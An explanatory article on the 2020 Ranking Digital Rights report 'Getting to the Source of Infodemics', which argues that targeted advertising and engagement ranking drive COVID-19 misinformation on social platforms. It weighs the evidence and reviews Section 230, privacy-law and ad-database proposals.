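# "Getting to the Source of Infodemics": the 2020 Ranking Digital Rights report on targeted advertising and misinformation

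## What the report is and what it argues

*Getting to the Source of Infodemics* is a policy report by Nathalie Maréchal, Rebecca MacKinnon and Jessica Dheere that New America, a think tank in Washington, published on 27 May 2020. It covers the false information about COVID-19 that circulated on Facebook, Twitter and Google's YouTube in the first months of the pandemic. The three companies had promised to control it but were failing. Maréchal, MacKinnon and Dheere traced the failure to the companies' business of selling advertising aimed at particular people, and to the algorithms that support that business. They addressed their proposals to the US Congress. Craig Newmark Philanthropies, the foundation of Craigslist's founder, paid for the work.

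The report is the second of a pair. Maréchal and the journalist Ellery Roberts Biddle published the first, *It's Not Just the Content, It's the Business Model*, on 17 March 2020, mainly with that year's presidential election in mind. Their diagnosis therefore came before most of the pandemic evidence, and the second report applied it to a new case, COVID-19. The work was also advocacy from the start. Ranking Digital Rights (2023) later called the March report part of "a necessary narrative shift" towards the business model, and supported its claim of influence with testimony from allies.

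### Ranking Digital Rights

All three authors worked for Ranking Digital Rights (RDR), a research programme that was then part of New America's Open Technology Institute. In her 2012 book *Consent of the Networked*, MacKinnon warned that technology companies held power over their users without being accountable to them. She founded RDR the following year. According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Ranking Digital Rights pays tribute to departing founder Rebecca MacKinnon*, she did so in response to readers who asked what she was going to do about the problem.

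Ranking Digital Rights (RDR)'s main product is the RDR Index, which scores technology and telecommunications companies on their published policies affecting free expression and privacy. The first edition, published in November 2015, covered 16 companies. The 2019 edition, on which the May report draws, covered 24, according to the World Economic Forum's *Ranking Digital Rights*. The World Benchmarking Alliance lists RDR's addition of indicators on algorithms and targeted advertising in 2020 among the programme's milestones. Relying on published policies limits everything the report takes from the Index. RDR's researchers can establish from these documents that Facebook disclosed little about how it ranks posts, but not how the ranking affected anyone.

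On 1 January 2024, RDR left New America for the World Benchmarking Alliance, a non-profit that ranks large companies on their social and environmental record. Its staff announced in *RDR embraces autonomy and community power* (20 April 2026) that it had become an independent initiative. By then it had produced seven editions of the Index. Superbloom Design is its fiscal sponsor, which means it handles RDR's money and administration. MacKinnon no longer runs RDR but is one of its community advisers.

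### The terms

In February 2020, the World Health Organization used the word *infodemic* for an excess of information, true and false, that makes it hard for people to find guidance they can trust. By that definition, even accurate reports could add to the problem if there were too many of them. Maréchal and colleagues cite the definition but write almost entirely about false information. This is usually called misinformation, whatever the motive behind it, and disinformation when someone spreads it to deceive.

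In targeted advertising, a platform uses data about its users to choose who sees an advertisement. Users provide some of the data, such as their age. The platform infers much of the rest from what they read, like and buy, and its inferences can be wrong. Google sells both targeted advertising and contextual advertising, which does not require a profile of the viewer. In contextual advertising, the advertiser pays to appear beside a certain kind of content, so a cooking video carries advertisements for cookware whoever is watching.

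Contextual advertising matters to the argument because it can fund a free service without profiling every user. Ranking Digital Rights (RDR) did not claim to know whether it could sustain a company the size of Facebook. In a later joint submission to the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, the Open Technology Institute and RDR listed contextual advertising and subscriptions among the alternatives to targeted advertising, and acknowledged that neither organization had studied whether these would be profitable.

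The last distinction comes from the March report, in which Maréchal and Biddle sorted the platforms' algorithms into two types. Content-shaping algorithms decide which posts, recommendations and advertisements each user sees. RDR explained in *Policymakers must focus on surveillance-based business models*, the post that announced the March report, that these algorithms apply the same logic to paid and unpaid material, showing each user whatever that user is most likely to engage with. Content moderation algorithms look for material that breaks the platform's rules so the company can remove, label or restrict it. Maréchal and Biddle thought politicians were arguing almost exclusively about moderation when they should have been arguing about content-shaping.

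### The argument

With those terms in place the reasoning of the two reports fits into four steps.

1. A company that sells targeted advertising earns more when it knows more about its users and when they stay longer. It therefore has reason to collect all the data it can and to design a service that holds attention. Each helps the other, since people who stay longer reveal more.
2. The company builds its content-shaping algorithms for that purpose. They favour sensational and controversial material, because people react to it, and they let anyone who pays aim a message at the users most likely to respond. Harmful falsehoods gain reach from the ranking and a receptive audience from the targeting.
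3. Content moderation works downstream of all this. Reviewers and their software deal with posts one at a time, often late and often mistakenly, while the systems that will spread the next post run on unchanged.
4. Lawmakers should therefore act upstream, on the collection of data, the targeting and the ranking.

The terms "upstream" and "downstream" come from the oil industry. Maréchal and colleagues compare misinformation to a pollutant, and moderation to a clean-up that never ends because nobody has changed the process that causes the spill. They call removing and labelling false claims an essential short-term measure, so they object only to a policy that includes nothing else.

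The companies clearly depend on advertising, which in 2019 brought in 98.5 per cent of Facebook's revenue, 86 per cent of Twitter's and 83 per cent of Google's, though none of the three disclosed how much of this came from targeted advertising. But the first step of the argument combines the incentive to collect data with the incentive to hold attention, and a company can have the second without the first. A platform that sold only contextual advertising would have much less use for profiles, but it would still earn more the longer people stayed, and could still rank posts by how strongly people react to them. Limits on data would probably weaken such ranking, an effect the authors count on, because it also relies on what the platform knows about each user, but they would not remove the incentive to hold attention.

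The wording of the causal claim also varies. In the executive summary of the May report, targeted advertising and its algorithms are "the root cause" of the companies' failure to stem misinformation. In the submission to the European body, they become "a root cause" of the spread of harmful content. The weaker version is easier to defend, because people invented miracle cures long before Facebook and Ranking Digital Rights itself places the platforms in a wider system of news organisations, politicians and celebrities. Its policy conclusion requires only that the business model makes the spread a good deal worse and that a law can change it.

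### Section 230 and the case against liability

The main rival proposal in 2020 was to make platforms legally liable for what their users post. In the US, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 largely prevents this.

Congress passed Section 230 to encourage online companies to review what they hosted, after two court rulings had made it legally safer not to. In the first case, which the Cato Institute (2026) recounts, an online publication called Cubby sued the online service CompuServe over libellous statements in a newsletter that CompuServe carried. CompuServe won in 1991 because it had not known what the newsletter contained. Four years later, a New York court treated a competing service, Prodigy, as the publisher of its users' messages because Prodigy moderated its boards.

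Under the central clause of Section 230, reproduced in *Interpreting the Ambiguities of Section 230*, no court may treat an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. Facebook therefore cannot lose a libel suit over a user's post, whereas a newspaper can lose one over a reader's letter that it prints. Feeney (2020), in *Defending the Indispensable*, describes a companion protection, under which moderating content does not make a service liable. Section 230 has exceptions, including federal criminal law and copyright.

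By the spring of 2020, politicians in both parties wanted to narrow or abolish this liability shield. RDR opposed them because it expected liability to damage free expression badly. It judges companies by international human rights standards, which protect free expression as well as privacy. A company that can be sued over every harmful post it leaves up, but loses nothing when it deletes a harmless one, will delete whatever looks risky. Axios' *Report urges alternative to tampering with tech's liability shield* (2020) described this as the central warning of the March report.

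Legal pressure to remove more content faster would cause more errors, because moderation software handles context and intent poorly. The Open Technology Institute and Ranking Digital Rights give examples of such errors. After Google began using machine learning to find extremist videos in 2017, it removed footage that groups such as the Syrian Archive had shared as evidence of human rights atrocities. Researchers at the University of Washington found that models trained to detect hate speech were 1.5 times more likely to flag tweets by African Americans, and 2.2 times more likely to flag tweets in African American English.

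Maréchal also objected that liability would address the wrong problem. She told Axios that governments were trying to make companies "censor better", although no company would ever rid the internet of problematic content. Even a platform that complied fully would keep ranking content and targeting ads as before. On Section 230, RDR therefore agreed with the companies it was criticising. They regarded their immunity as vital and were likely to find transparency rules much easier to accept.

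Not everyone who shares this diagnosis accepts the conclusion. In testimony to Congress, Stanger (2024) also blamed an advertising business that optimises for engagement, but favoured repealing Section 230 altogether, arguing that the shield lets companies do as they please. Sylvain (2021), in *Platform Realism, Informational Inequality, and Section 230 Reform*, argues that companies have too few legal duties concerning the discrimination they facilitate and the disinformation they deliver, and that consumers and historically marginalised groups suffer most as a result. The disagreement seems to depend on whether a platform facing lawsuits would redesign its ranking and advertising, or keep both and delete more posts. RDR expected the deletions. Its examples show that moderation software makes mistakes, which supports the forecast but does not prove it.

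Courts have since made a middle position possible, because a platform can be liable for what it does with a post as well as for the post itself. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the algorithm's recommendations were TikTok's own speech. The Federalist Society's *Let the Algorithm Speak?* explains that Section 230 does not cover a platform's own speech. The ruling matches the distinction Maréchal and Biddle drew between content and its amplification, but it leads to the lawsuits they hoped to avoid. Public Knowledge's *A Policy Primer for Free Expression and Content Moderation, Part III* presents a related route, claims about defective product design, as promising if the claims do not depend on the harmfulness of what users posted.

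RDR's worry about over-removal now also applies to laws about algorithms. *Anderson, Algorithms, and Section 230 After NetChoice* warns of a new "moderator's dilemma" if Section 230 does not cover algorithms, with litigation costs weighing most on small platforms. The Future of Free Speech's *I Built This Algo Brick by Brick* (2025) presents the choice of what to promote, demote or exclude as editorial discretion that the First Amendment protects. If that is right, a law about ranking faces the same constitutional objection as a law about posts, so RDR cannot solve the free-speech problem just by shifting attention from posts to ranking. A law about data collection is less exposed to that objection, which Maréchal and colleagues gave as one reason to prefer privacy legislation.

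### Antitrust and the recommendations

Other critics of the platforms wanted to break them up. Maréchal and colleagues considered competition, possible break-ups and interoperability (the ability of users of one service to interact with users of another) useful against problems that the companies' enormous scale makes worse. But they did not think these measures would be enough. It follows from the first step of their argument that three smaller companies selling the same targeted advertising would have the same motive to collect data and hold users' attention.

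The report's recommendations fall into four groups: a federal privacy law that restricts data collection and targeting, a public database of online advertisements, mandatory disclosure and human rights due diligence, and stronger rights for shareholders. RDR did not expect Congress to act before the November 2020 election, so in its launch post, *To stem misinformation online, Congress must address targeted advertising*, it asked Facebook, Google and Twitter to curtail political ad targeting voluntarily in the meantime. In *New calls to curtail tech's targeted political advertising* (2020), Axios considered major changes unlikely so late in the campaign from companies that had just spent months writing their policies.

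## How targeted advertising and ranking are said to spread misinformation

Maréchal and colleagues describe how an advertiser can pay a platform to show a false claim to the people most likely to believe it, and how the platform's ranking can show it to them without anyone paying.

### From data to delivery

Facebook records what its users post, like and follow, and whom they are connected to. Google, Facebook and Twitter also track people across other websites with cookies, small files that let a company recognise a returning browser, and they buy records of offline behaviour from credit card companies and data brokers. Software uses this data to infer things that users never declared, such as their politics, and sorts users into audience categories. An advertiser picks a category from a menu, and the platform's delivery software then selects who sees the advertisement, favouring people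 who seem most likely to respond.

For political advertising on Facebook, Maréchal and colleagues listed three ways to reach an audience as of May 2020:

- A campaign could upload a custom audience, for example a list of people taken from voter registration rolls or donor records.
- It could ask Facebook to find more users who resembled the people on its list in demographics, interests and other data.
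- It could choose from Facebook's own audience categories.

Targeted advertising lets a campaign tell different groups different things, even contradictory ones. According to the report, advertisers targeted African American users in swing states in 2016 and 2018, giving some of them false information about when and how to vote and flooding others with attacks on the advertiser's opponent. Google and Twitter stopped letting advertisers target users by political affiliation in late 2019.

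In the unpaid route, the platform ranks ordinary posts by how strongly it expects each user to react, so a user who lingers over one conspiracy video is likely to get another. Maréchal and colleagues add that the same ranking hides false posts from people who would have flagged or rebutted them. This is plausible, but they offer no measurement of it. Someone can combine the two routes by "boosting" an ordinary post, which means paying to show it to more users or to a chosen category of users.

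### Test advertisements, a hat and the lockdown protests

In March 2020 Kaveh Waddell, a journalist at Consumer Reports, set up a Facebook page for a fake organisation and submitted advertisements about the coronavirus. Some called it a hoax or told people to ignore social distancing, and one recommended small daily doses of bleach. Facebook approved seven of the advertisements, which remained scheduled for about a week before Waddell withdrew them. According to Search Engine Journal, Facebook rejected only a version with a picture of a respiration mask, a product it had barred from advertisements, and approved the word "HOAX". When Waddell contacted the company, it disabled his account and said that it had already removed millions of advertisements and listings under its COVID-19 policies. Sarah Roberts, a UCLA professor who studies content moderation, called the review system "porous and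 under-resourced".

Waddell's test is good evidence that Facebook's review of advertisements had failed, but not that misinformation spread, because nobody saw the advertisements. It also has little to do with targeting, since a company that sold only contextual advertising and reviewed it as carelessly would also have approved the bleach advertisement.

Aaron Sankin's case is closer to the alleged mechanism. On 16 April, Sankin, a reporter at The Markup, which investigates technology companies, saw an advertisement in his Facebook feed for a hat that would supposedly shield his head from mobile phone radiation. At the time, conspiracy theorists were blaming the pandemic on 5G phone masts, and vandals in Britain had set fire to at least 20 of them. Facebook explained that the hat's maker, Lambs, wanted to reach people whom Facebook thought were interested in "pseudoscience". Sankin reported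 in his Markup article *Want to Find a Misinformed Public?* (2020) that this category contained more than 78 million people. He paid to target them with one of The Markup's own posts, and Facebook approved it, within minutes on Instagram. Facebook had been assigning users to the category since at least late 2016 and deleted it after he asked about it.

Software had tagged the 78 million users with an interest, but they were not necessarily believers. Sankin was one of them, possibly because he had been researching coronavirus conspiracy groups for his work. Lambs was not promoting a falsehood about COVID-19, and its chief executive, Art Menard de Calenge, called the theories linking the virus to 5G "completely baseless".

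He also told Sankin that Lambs had never selected the category and that Facebook had matched the hat to it on its own. He had an obvious reason to say so, and outsiders could not check, since Facebook's public library of advertisements did not show targeting. If he was right, Facebook's software found a receptive audience for a dubious product without anyone choosing that audience, as one would expect if the argument is right. Maréchal and colleagues go further and suggest that Facebook's systems could identify which advertisements contained pseudoscience. That doesn't quite follow, because software can learn that a certain group clicks on a hat without any information about whether the hat works. Still, Facebook could have had people review advertisements matched to this category, and it seems not to have done so.

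Kate Starbird, who studies online conspiracy theories at the University of Washington, told Sankin that people who believe one such theory are easier to convince of the next. A category like this would therefore be useful to anyone spreading falsehoods. The number of advertisers who used it is unknown.

The biggest pandemic example has the weakest link to advertising. In April, protesters gathered at state capitols across the US to demand an end to stay-at-home orders, organising largely through Facebook groups. First Draft, which researched disinformation, counted more than 100 state-specific groups created within two weeks, according to a report carried by the broadcaster KGW. The groups had attracted over 900,000 members and organised at least 49 events. In *Virus misinformation flourishes in online protest groups*, Seitz (2020) found posts in the groups claiming that officials were inflating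 the death count and that the government would force people to get vaccinated. Several of the groups belonged to the Dorr brothers, who ran pro-gun organisations in the Midwest.

The available accounts of how the groups grew mostly describe people sharing posts and events, while Maréchal and colleagues stress the protests' wealthy and experienced backers. Michele Even, who helped run groups in Minnesota and Wisconsin, told Seitz that she and some trusted friends "threw it up on Facebook Sunday night" and had over a thousand shares for their event by Friday. For Snopes' *Anti-Lockdown Protests Originated With Tight-Knit Group Who Share Bigger Goal* (2020), reporters collected nearly 1,000 instances of an account sharing one of 39 protest events to a Facebook group. In Michigan, they traced the early promotion to a small circle of pro-Trump activists, some of whom posted the same event to four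 or more groups with no more than a minute between posts. The Michigan Freedom Fund, which has links to the wealthy DeVos family and co-hosted the first big protest there, said it had spent $250 on Facebook advertisements for the event.

Deadline Detroit reported that Mighty Michigan, a page that mostly attacked the state's governor and legislature, had spent more than $165,000 on Facebook advertising in Michigan since September 2019. Much of that period came before the pandemic, and opposing a governor is not misinformation. But the spending shows that people on the protesters' side could buy political reach on a scale well beyond $250.

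Maréchal and colleagues concede that nobody outside the companies can document how far targeted advertising boosted COVID-19 misinformation. They point out instead that many of the pages sharing it could easily afford advertising and had administrators who knew how to use it, which shows that these pages could have advertised but not that they did. The missing data isn't strong evidence against the report's argument either, because the companies hold it. Facebook's recommendations may also have boosted some of the unpaid sharing. Snopes found part of its list of protests through recommendations of related events, so the platform was directing people from one protest to others, though nobody has reported how many people followed.

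### How many false posts stayed up

To describe the scale of the problem, Maréchal and colleagues combined a figure from Facebook with a sample from the Reuters Institute at Oxford. The institute's *Types, sources, and claims of COVID-19 misinformation* sampled 225 items at random from 1,253 English-language fact-checks that were published between January and the end of March 2020 and had rated a claim false or misleading. It found that on Twitter 59 per cent of the posts rated false were still up with no direct warning label, compared with 27 per cent on YouTube and 24 per cent on Facebook.

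Facebook's figure comes from *An Update on Our Work to Keep People Informed and Limit Misinformation* (Rosen, 2020). Guy Rosen, the company's vice-president for integrity, wrote that in March it had put warnings on about 40 million posts related to COVID-19, based on some 4,000 fact-checking articles. Maréchal and colleagues concluded that "millions" of pieces of misinformation must have remained in circulation. They did not show their calculation, but they presumably reasoned that if Facebook missed 24 per cent of false posts, the 40 million it labelled were the other 76 per cent. The total would then be 40 million ÷ 0.76, or about 52.6 million, which leaves roughly 12.6 million without a label.

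The calculation assumes that Facebook missed copies of a false post as often as it missed the original. The Oxford researchers recorded only the first or main post for each claim. Facebook's 40 million posts average about 10,000 per article, and most are presumably duplicates matched by software. Software probably finds exact copies reliably but reworded ones much less reliably. The miss rate for all false posts, including copies, could therefore be well above or below 24 per cent.

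Two other problems suggest that 12.6 million is too low. Many of the fact-checkers in the Oxford corpus worked for Facebook under contract, and their verdicts triggered its labels, so the sample probably overstates the share of false posts that Facebook acted on. The sample also leaves out every false post that no fact-checker examined. The 76 per cent includes posts that Facebook removed as well as those it labelled, while the 40 million covers only labels, but Rosen put removals in the hundreds of thousands, too few to change the result much.

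The campaign group Avaaz found warning labels on only 16 per cent of a sample of health misinformation that fact-checkers had already debunked. Using that rate in the same calculation would leave 210 million posts unlabelled. Avaaz's sample covered health misinformation generally, so 210 million should not be taken as an estimate for COVID-19. But the difference between the two results, a factor of almost 17, comes entirely from the choice of sample. "Millions" is probably right and may well be an understatement, but it does not show how many people saw the posts or whether targeting or ranking had brought the posts to them.

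### Is the business model the root cause?

The Reuters Institute concluded that there was "no single root cause" behind the spread of coronavirus misinformation. Politicians, celebrities and other prominent people were responsible for 20 per cent of the claims in its sample but 69 per cent of the engagement, although it could find engagement data for only 145 of the 225 items. A president's false claim spreads widely because of his office, and although ranking may spread it further, television would have carried it anyway.

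The researchers also saw little sign of a profit motive. Only 3 per cent of the items were obviously linked to cures or protective equipment for sale, and 4 per cent were on websites built to earn money from advertising. They warned that fact-checkers may overlook low-grade commercial material. The finding concerns only the people who post falsehoods, while Maréchal and colleagues are mainly concerned with the platform's motive. Facebook earns money from the attention a false post attracts, whether or not the person who posted it wanted to make money.

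Advertising can also pay the people who create misinformation. Diaz Ruiz, in *What is the Disinformation Economy?*, argues that because engagement brings in revenue, platforms and content creators have a financial reason to promote inflammatory material. The Carter Center and The McCain Institute's *The Disinformation Economy* (2024) reports that sites accounting for 81 per cent of the estimated traffic to known sources of disinformation had direct access to programmatic advertising, which software buys and sells automatically across the web. But these sites made up on average only 2.9 per cent of the traffic to all the rated sites that the advertising systems served. Disinformation sites therefore seem to depend on advertising much more than the advertising industry depends on them, and the industry could drop them with little loss.

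Experiments on ranking give the causal claim mixed support. Around the 2020 US election, Facebook's parent company, now called Meta, let outside academics change what consenting users saw. Guess and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, switched some Facebook and Instagram users to a feed that showed the newest posts first. These users spent much less time on the platforms, which fits the claim that companies rank posts to hold attention. But they saw more material from untrustworthy sources than users with the ordinary feed did, and their political attitudes did not measurably change over three months. Bagchi and colleagues (2024) objected that Meta had made emergency changes to its ranking around the election, so the ordinary feed used for comparison contained less untrustworthy news than usual.

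If that objection is correct, it helps Maréchal and colleagues in one way, since it means a company can cut the reach of bad information by adjusting its ranking. Facebook had found the same on a smaller scale. Views of posts that fact-checkers had rated false fell by an average of 80 per cent when it demoted them. Ranking for engagement also appears to favour provocative material. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli and colleagues (2025) compared Twitter's ranked timeline with a chronological one and found that the ranked version amplified angry tweets and tweets hostile to the other political side. Such tweets are not necessarily false, though, and the case that engagement ranking favours falsehood is weaker.

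The best experiment on advertising supports the sceptics. In *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram before the 2020 US Election*, Allcott and colleagues (2025) studied about 37,000 Facebook users and 26,000 Instagram users, and removed political advertisements from the feeds of a randomly chosen part of each group for the six weeks before the vote. They detected no effect on political knowledge, polarisation, turnout or opinions of the candidates. Most of the presidential advertisements had gone to each party's own supporters, and many were appeals for money. This is strong evidence against the idea that targeted political advertising was steering voters in 2020. It is much weaker evidence about the effect of a false medical claim aimed at frightened people, who may have had no settled opinion in the early months of a pandemic.

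The strongest later evidence for the delivery mechanism concerns fraudulent advertisements. In November 2025, Jeff Horwitz of the news agency Reuters reported from internal documents that Meta had projected that about 10 per cent of its 2024 revenue, some $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. Meta called the estimate rough and overly inclusive. The documents also described how users who clicked on scam advertisements were likely to see more of them, because the system that personalises advertising treated the click as a sign of interest. This resembles the case of the pseudoscience hat, but on a far larger scale and documented in the company's own records. Unlike most people who spread misinformation, scam advertisers pay the platform, so the finding is evidence about paid advertising but not about the spread of unpaid posts.

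Together, this evidence supports a weaker claim than "the root cause". Ranking Digital Rights itself, in *Misinformation By Design* (2023), summarised the March report as arguing that misinformation and hate speech were "not the sole product" of poor content moderation, which few people would dispute.

The companies' replies did little to settle the matter. Facebook and Google responded to the March report in April 2020, but Twitter did not (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Tech companies' surveillance-based business models raise human rights concerns & threaten democracy*, 2020). Facebook (2020) began its response by citing its investment in human rights policies and its appointment of a human rights director.

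In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Amplification and Its Discontents*, Daphne Keller, a former associate general counsel at Google, accepts that ranking and recommendations have done real damage. But she questions whether a law could regulate "amplification," because the word fits almost any act that draws attention to information. It can cover a recommended video, a prominent place on the screen, or users forwarding election falsehoods on WhatsApp, where chats have no ranked feed. She also points out that US courts examine a law that makes speech less visible as strictly as one that bans it.

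Keller left advertisements out of her essay, so she does not answer the argument about targeting. Her view on remedies is close to that of Maréchal and colleagues. She thinks rules based on privacy or competition are the most promising, since they need not single out any message. She expects the big platforms to fight such rules harder than any others.

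## Limits on data and targeting, and a public database of advertisements

The privacy law that Maréchal and colleagues proposed would cut off much of the data that targeting and ranking depend on. They called such a law "perhaps the strongest tool" Congress had against misinformation. In 2020 the US had privacy laws for sectors such as health care and education, but no general one. They also proposed a public database of advertisements, which would let outsiders see how advertisers used whatever targeting remained.

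### The privacy rules

The law would start with data minimisation, meaning that a company could collect and keep only the data it needs to deliver its service to the user, whatever its business model. Maréchal and colleagues would not count targeted advertising as part of a service's purpose unless the company tells the public that it is the primary purpose, which no social network would want to do. They reason that users would get the same benefit if the company made its money some other way. Without this rule, Facebook could argue that it needs to know its users' interests because advertising pays for the site.

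The clause that treats advertising as an illegitimate reason to collect data would account for most of the law's effect, but it is also the easiest part to attack in court. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that restricted the use of pharmacy records for marketing drugs to doctors, partly because the law singled out marketing while allowing other uses. The clause is open to the same challenge, so privacy law avoids the First Amendment less completely than the report suggests. A limit that applied to every use would probably be safer.

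To collect more than the minimum data, a company would need the user's active consent, and it could not turn away people who refused. Users could not consent to discriminatory advertising or to the collection of data that would enable it. This rule is less paternalistic than it may look, because the person who consents is often not the one who loses. The report cites job advertisements that employers targeted by gender or race, sometimes because they wanted applicants who resembled their current staff. If a man agrees to such targeting, he gives up nothing, but women who were never asked don't see the job.

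Advertisers also could not use identifying information to reach specific individuals, which would end custom audiences. They could target people only by what they had chosen to tell the platform, such as their preferred language, broad region or the teams they support. Users could also pick a broad audience category or subscribe to an advertiser's updates.

Maréchal and colleagues call this volunteered information "first-party data". The advertising industry uses the term more loosely, for anything a company learns from its own users, including what they click. Ranking Digital Rights (2022) also used it that way in a comment to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, describing Google's records of its users' searches as first-party data. A statute that used the term without the report's definition would leave Facebook free to target people by their likes.

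These limits would cost advertisers money. Wernerfelt, Tuchman, Shapiro and Moakler, a team that included Meta researchers, estimated in 2022 that the median advertiser on Meta would pay about 37 per cent more for each new customer without data from outside the platform. They found signs that small advertisers would suffer most. A local shop can't use a national campaign to find customers instead. The proposed rules go further than the loss of outside data that the team studied, because they also bar targeting by behaviour on the platform.

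The report answers that users who find targeted advertising useful can opt in. Apple introduced something close to an opt-in rule in 2021, when it made iPhone apps ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. Most people refused, and Meta estimated the loss to its 2022 revenue at about $10 billion. The refusals weaken the claim that people want targeted advertising, but they also suggest that an opt-in rule would have almost the same effects and costs as a ban.

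Under the remaining rules, users could obtain everything a company held on them, including its inferences, and have it deleted on request or when they closed their accounts. Two companies could exchange data only if one was working for the other and the service required it. Independent auditors would check compliance, and either the FTC or a new agency would enforce the law and receive enough money to do so.

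### What Europe's enforcement showed

Maréchal and colleagues put so much weight on the agency because enforcement had been weak in Europe. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, took effect in May 2018. Two years later, Google was the only technology giant that regulators had fined under it, and the €50 million fine was about a tenth of the company's sales for one day. National regulators had little money and long backlogs.

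A case about the purpose rule was pending when the report came out. The Austrian campaigner Max Schrems had complained in May 2018 that Facebook made people accept data collection for advertising as a condition of using its social network. In January 2023, Ireland's regulator fined Meta €390 million and rejected its argument that its contract with users justified behavioural advertising. Europe had thus adopted much the same principle as the report. Meta later offered Europeans a choice between paying for a subscription and accepting the tracking. In April 2025, the European Commission fined it €200 million over that arrangement under a different law, the Digital Markets Act.

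The fines have grown since 2020, but Meta could still replace one justification with another and keep targeting ads while regulators reviewed each one. More funding for regulators would shorten the cases. A clear statutory rule might help more, because it would leave less to argue about. The report's draft is better than the GDPR on this point because it explicitly states that advertising is not the purpose and that a company may not make access depend on extra data.

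### The database

The Honest Ads Act, first introduced in Congress in 2017, would require platforms to keep a public file of the political advertisements they show, as broadcasters already must. Each entry would contain a copy of the advertisement, a description of its target audience, the number of views, the dates and times it ran, the rates charged and the buyer's contact details. The advertisement libraries that Facebook and Google ran voluntarily in 2020 left out targeting information, although Reddit's included it.

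Maréchal and colleagues wanted Congress to pass the bill and then extend it to every online advertisement, with a database that regulators and researchers could audit. A database of political advertisements depends on political advertisers identifying themselves, and nobody knows how many fail to do so. Issue advertisements are even harder to identify, because almost any public question can be political. The ban on political advertising that Twitter's chief executive, Jack Dorsey, announced in October 2019 covered issue advertisements from public-interest groups, but the policy Twitter published a few weeks later was narrower. With a database of all advertisements, nobody would have to decide which ones are political. It would also include advertisements for false cures and let researchers check housing and job advertisements against civil rights law.

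American courts may limit such a duty. Maryland passed a law in 2018 that made websites publish details of the political advertisements they carried and keep records for state inspectors. In *Washington Post v. McManus* (2019), a federal appeals court held that Maryland could not apply the law to newspapers. The judges left open whether a state could impose the same duty on Facebook. But they objected that the law placed a burden on companies that carried political speech, which gave them a reason to stop carrying it. Google had already stopped taking political advertisements in Maryland.

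That objection is weaker against a database of all advertising. A platform can easily stop carrying political advertisements, which earn it little and cause it trouble, but it cannot stop carrying all advertisements if it depends on them for revenue. The broader rule would still require platforms to disclose far more, including some commercially sensitive information, and the Supreme Court has not said how much of this a state may demand.

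### The radiation hat under these rules

The radiation-hat advertisement that Facebook showed to Aaron Sankin illustrates how these proposals would work. The rules would forbid an advertiser from using the inferred "pseudoscience" category, and data minimisation should have stopped Facebook from compiling it. The database would show the hat, its maker Lambs, what Lambs paid for the advertisement and how many people saw it.

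The database would be less certain to show the word "pseudoscience." The Honest Ads Act would require a description of the audience that the advertisement targets, and Lambs said it had never chosen the category. A platform could therefore truthfully report the broad audience that Lambs selected and omit the narrower one that the platform's software found. To reveal that narrower audience, the law would have to require a record of how the platform delivered the advertisement as well as what the buyer requested.

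Lambs could also have reached much the same people without a profile by paying to appear beside videos about the dangers of 5G, because people interested in the subject choose to watch them. On Facebook, contextual advertising would still involve profiling, because Facebook ranks the posts beside an advertisement for each user. None of the rules concern whether an advertisement is true. The database would record an advertisement like Consumer Reports' bleach test only after people had started to see it.

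### How far the rules reach unpaid posts

Most of the pandemic misinformation was unpaid, and the report proposes less to address it. The specific limits apply to advertisers, while the ranking of ordinary posts comes under the general rule on data minimisation and users' control over data that the service does not need.

Platforms would clearly lose some of the data they use to rank posts, including data bought from brokers and data from tracking people on other websites. But a platform can rank posts quite well from what people do on the platform itself, such as whom they follow and how long they watch. It is unclear whether that data is necessary to deliver the service. Facebook would say that a personalised feed is the service, and many of its users would agree. A regulator could reply that people joined to see their friends' posts, which Facebook can show chronologically. Maréchal and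 colleagues would judge necessity from the user's point of view, but this does not settle the question because users want different things.

"Getting to the Source of Infodemics" quotes Alex Campbell, who argued in *Just Security* that without detailed data on users' politics, age, location and gender, disinformation would be more likely to get "lost in the noise". This is plausible for a falsehood aimed at a small group, but less so for one that many people want to share. A platform could rank posts by total shares, without using personal profiles, and still favour whatever makes people angry. The lockdown protest groups grew largely because members passed events to one another, and the privacy law would not have affected that. In the election experiment described earlier, users with a chronological feed saw more untrustworthy material, which is another reason not to assume that less personalisation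 means less misinformation.

### The request before the 2020 election

Maréchal and colleagues asked the companies to consider three ways of restricting advertising before the November 2020 vote. The companies could limit targeting to the categories available to print and broadcast advertisers, such as geographic area. They could instead stop all advertisers from targeting individuals until after the election, or sell only contextual advertising for the three months before it. The last option would have affected about a quarter of a year's advertising sales. As a fallback, Maréchal and colleagues asked the companies to assess threats to the election rapidly and publish the results.

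Facebook refused new political advertisements in the final week of the campaign, and both Facebook and Google suspended political advertising after the polls closed. Neither step changed targeting during most of the campaign. The report predicted that its own measures would "dramatically reduce the flow and impact" of election misinformation. Allcott and colleagues found no detectable effect from political advertisements, which makes a dramatic effect on voters hard to believe. However, their experiment did not measure what would have happened if all targeted advertising, including commercial advertising, had stopped.

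### American law since 2020

Congress has still not passed a general privacy law. The nearest attempt was the American Data Privacy and Protection Act of 2022, which included a duty of data minimisation. A House committee approved it by 53 votes to 2, but the full House never voted on it. Its successor, the American Privacy Rights Act of 2024, also failed. IAPP's *US Republicans introduce latest comprehensive privacy legislation* describes both as bipartisan efforts. Quinlan (2026), in *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026*, reports that some past bills lost support because lawmakers from California and elsewhere did not want a federal law to override their states' own.

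John Joyce of Pennsylvania introduced the current House Republican bill, the SECURE Data Act, in April 2026. It resembles the 2020 proposal more in wording than in effect. A clause quoted in *America Needs a Strong Privacy Law*, by the privacy advocacy group EPIC, requires a company to limit collection to what is "reasonably necessary in relation to each purpose" it has disclosed to the consumer. A company that discloses targeted advertising as a purpose may therefore collect data for it, which the report's purpose clause is meant to prevent. EPIC argues that the bill would entrench the present system.

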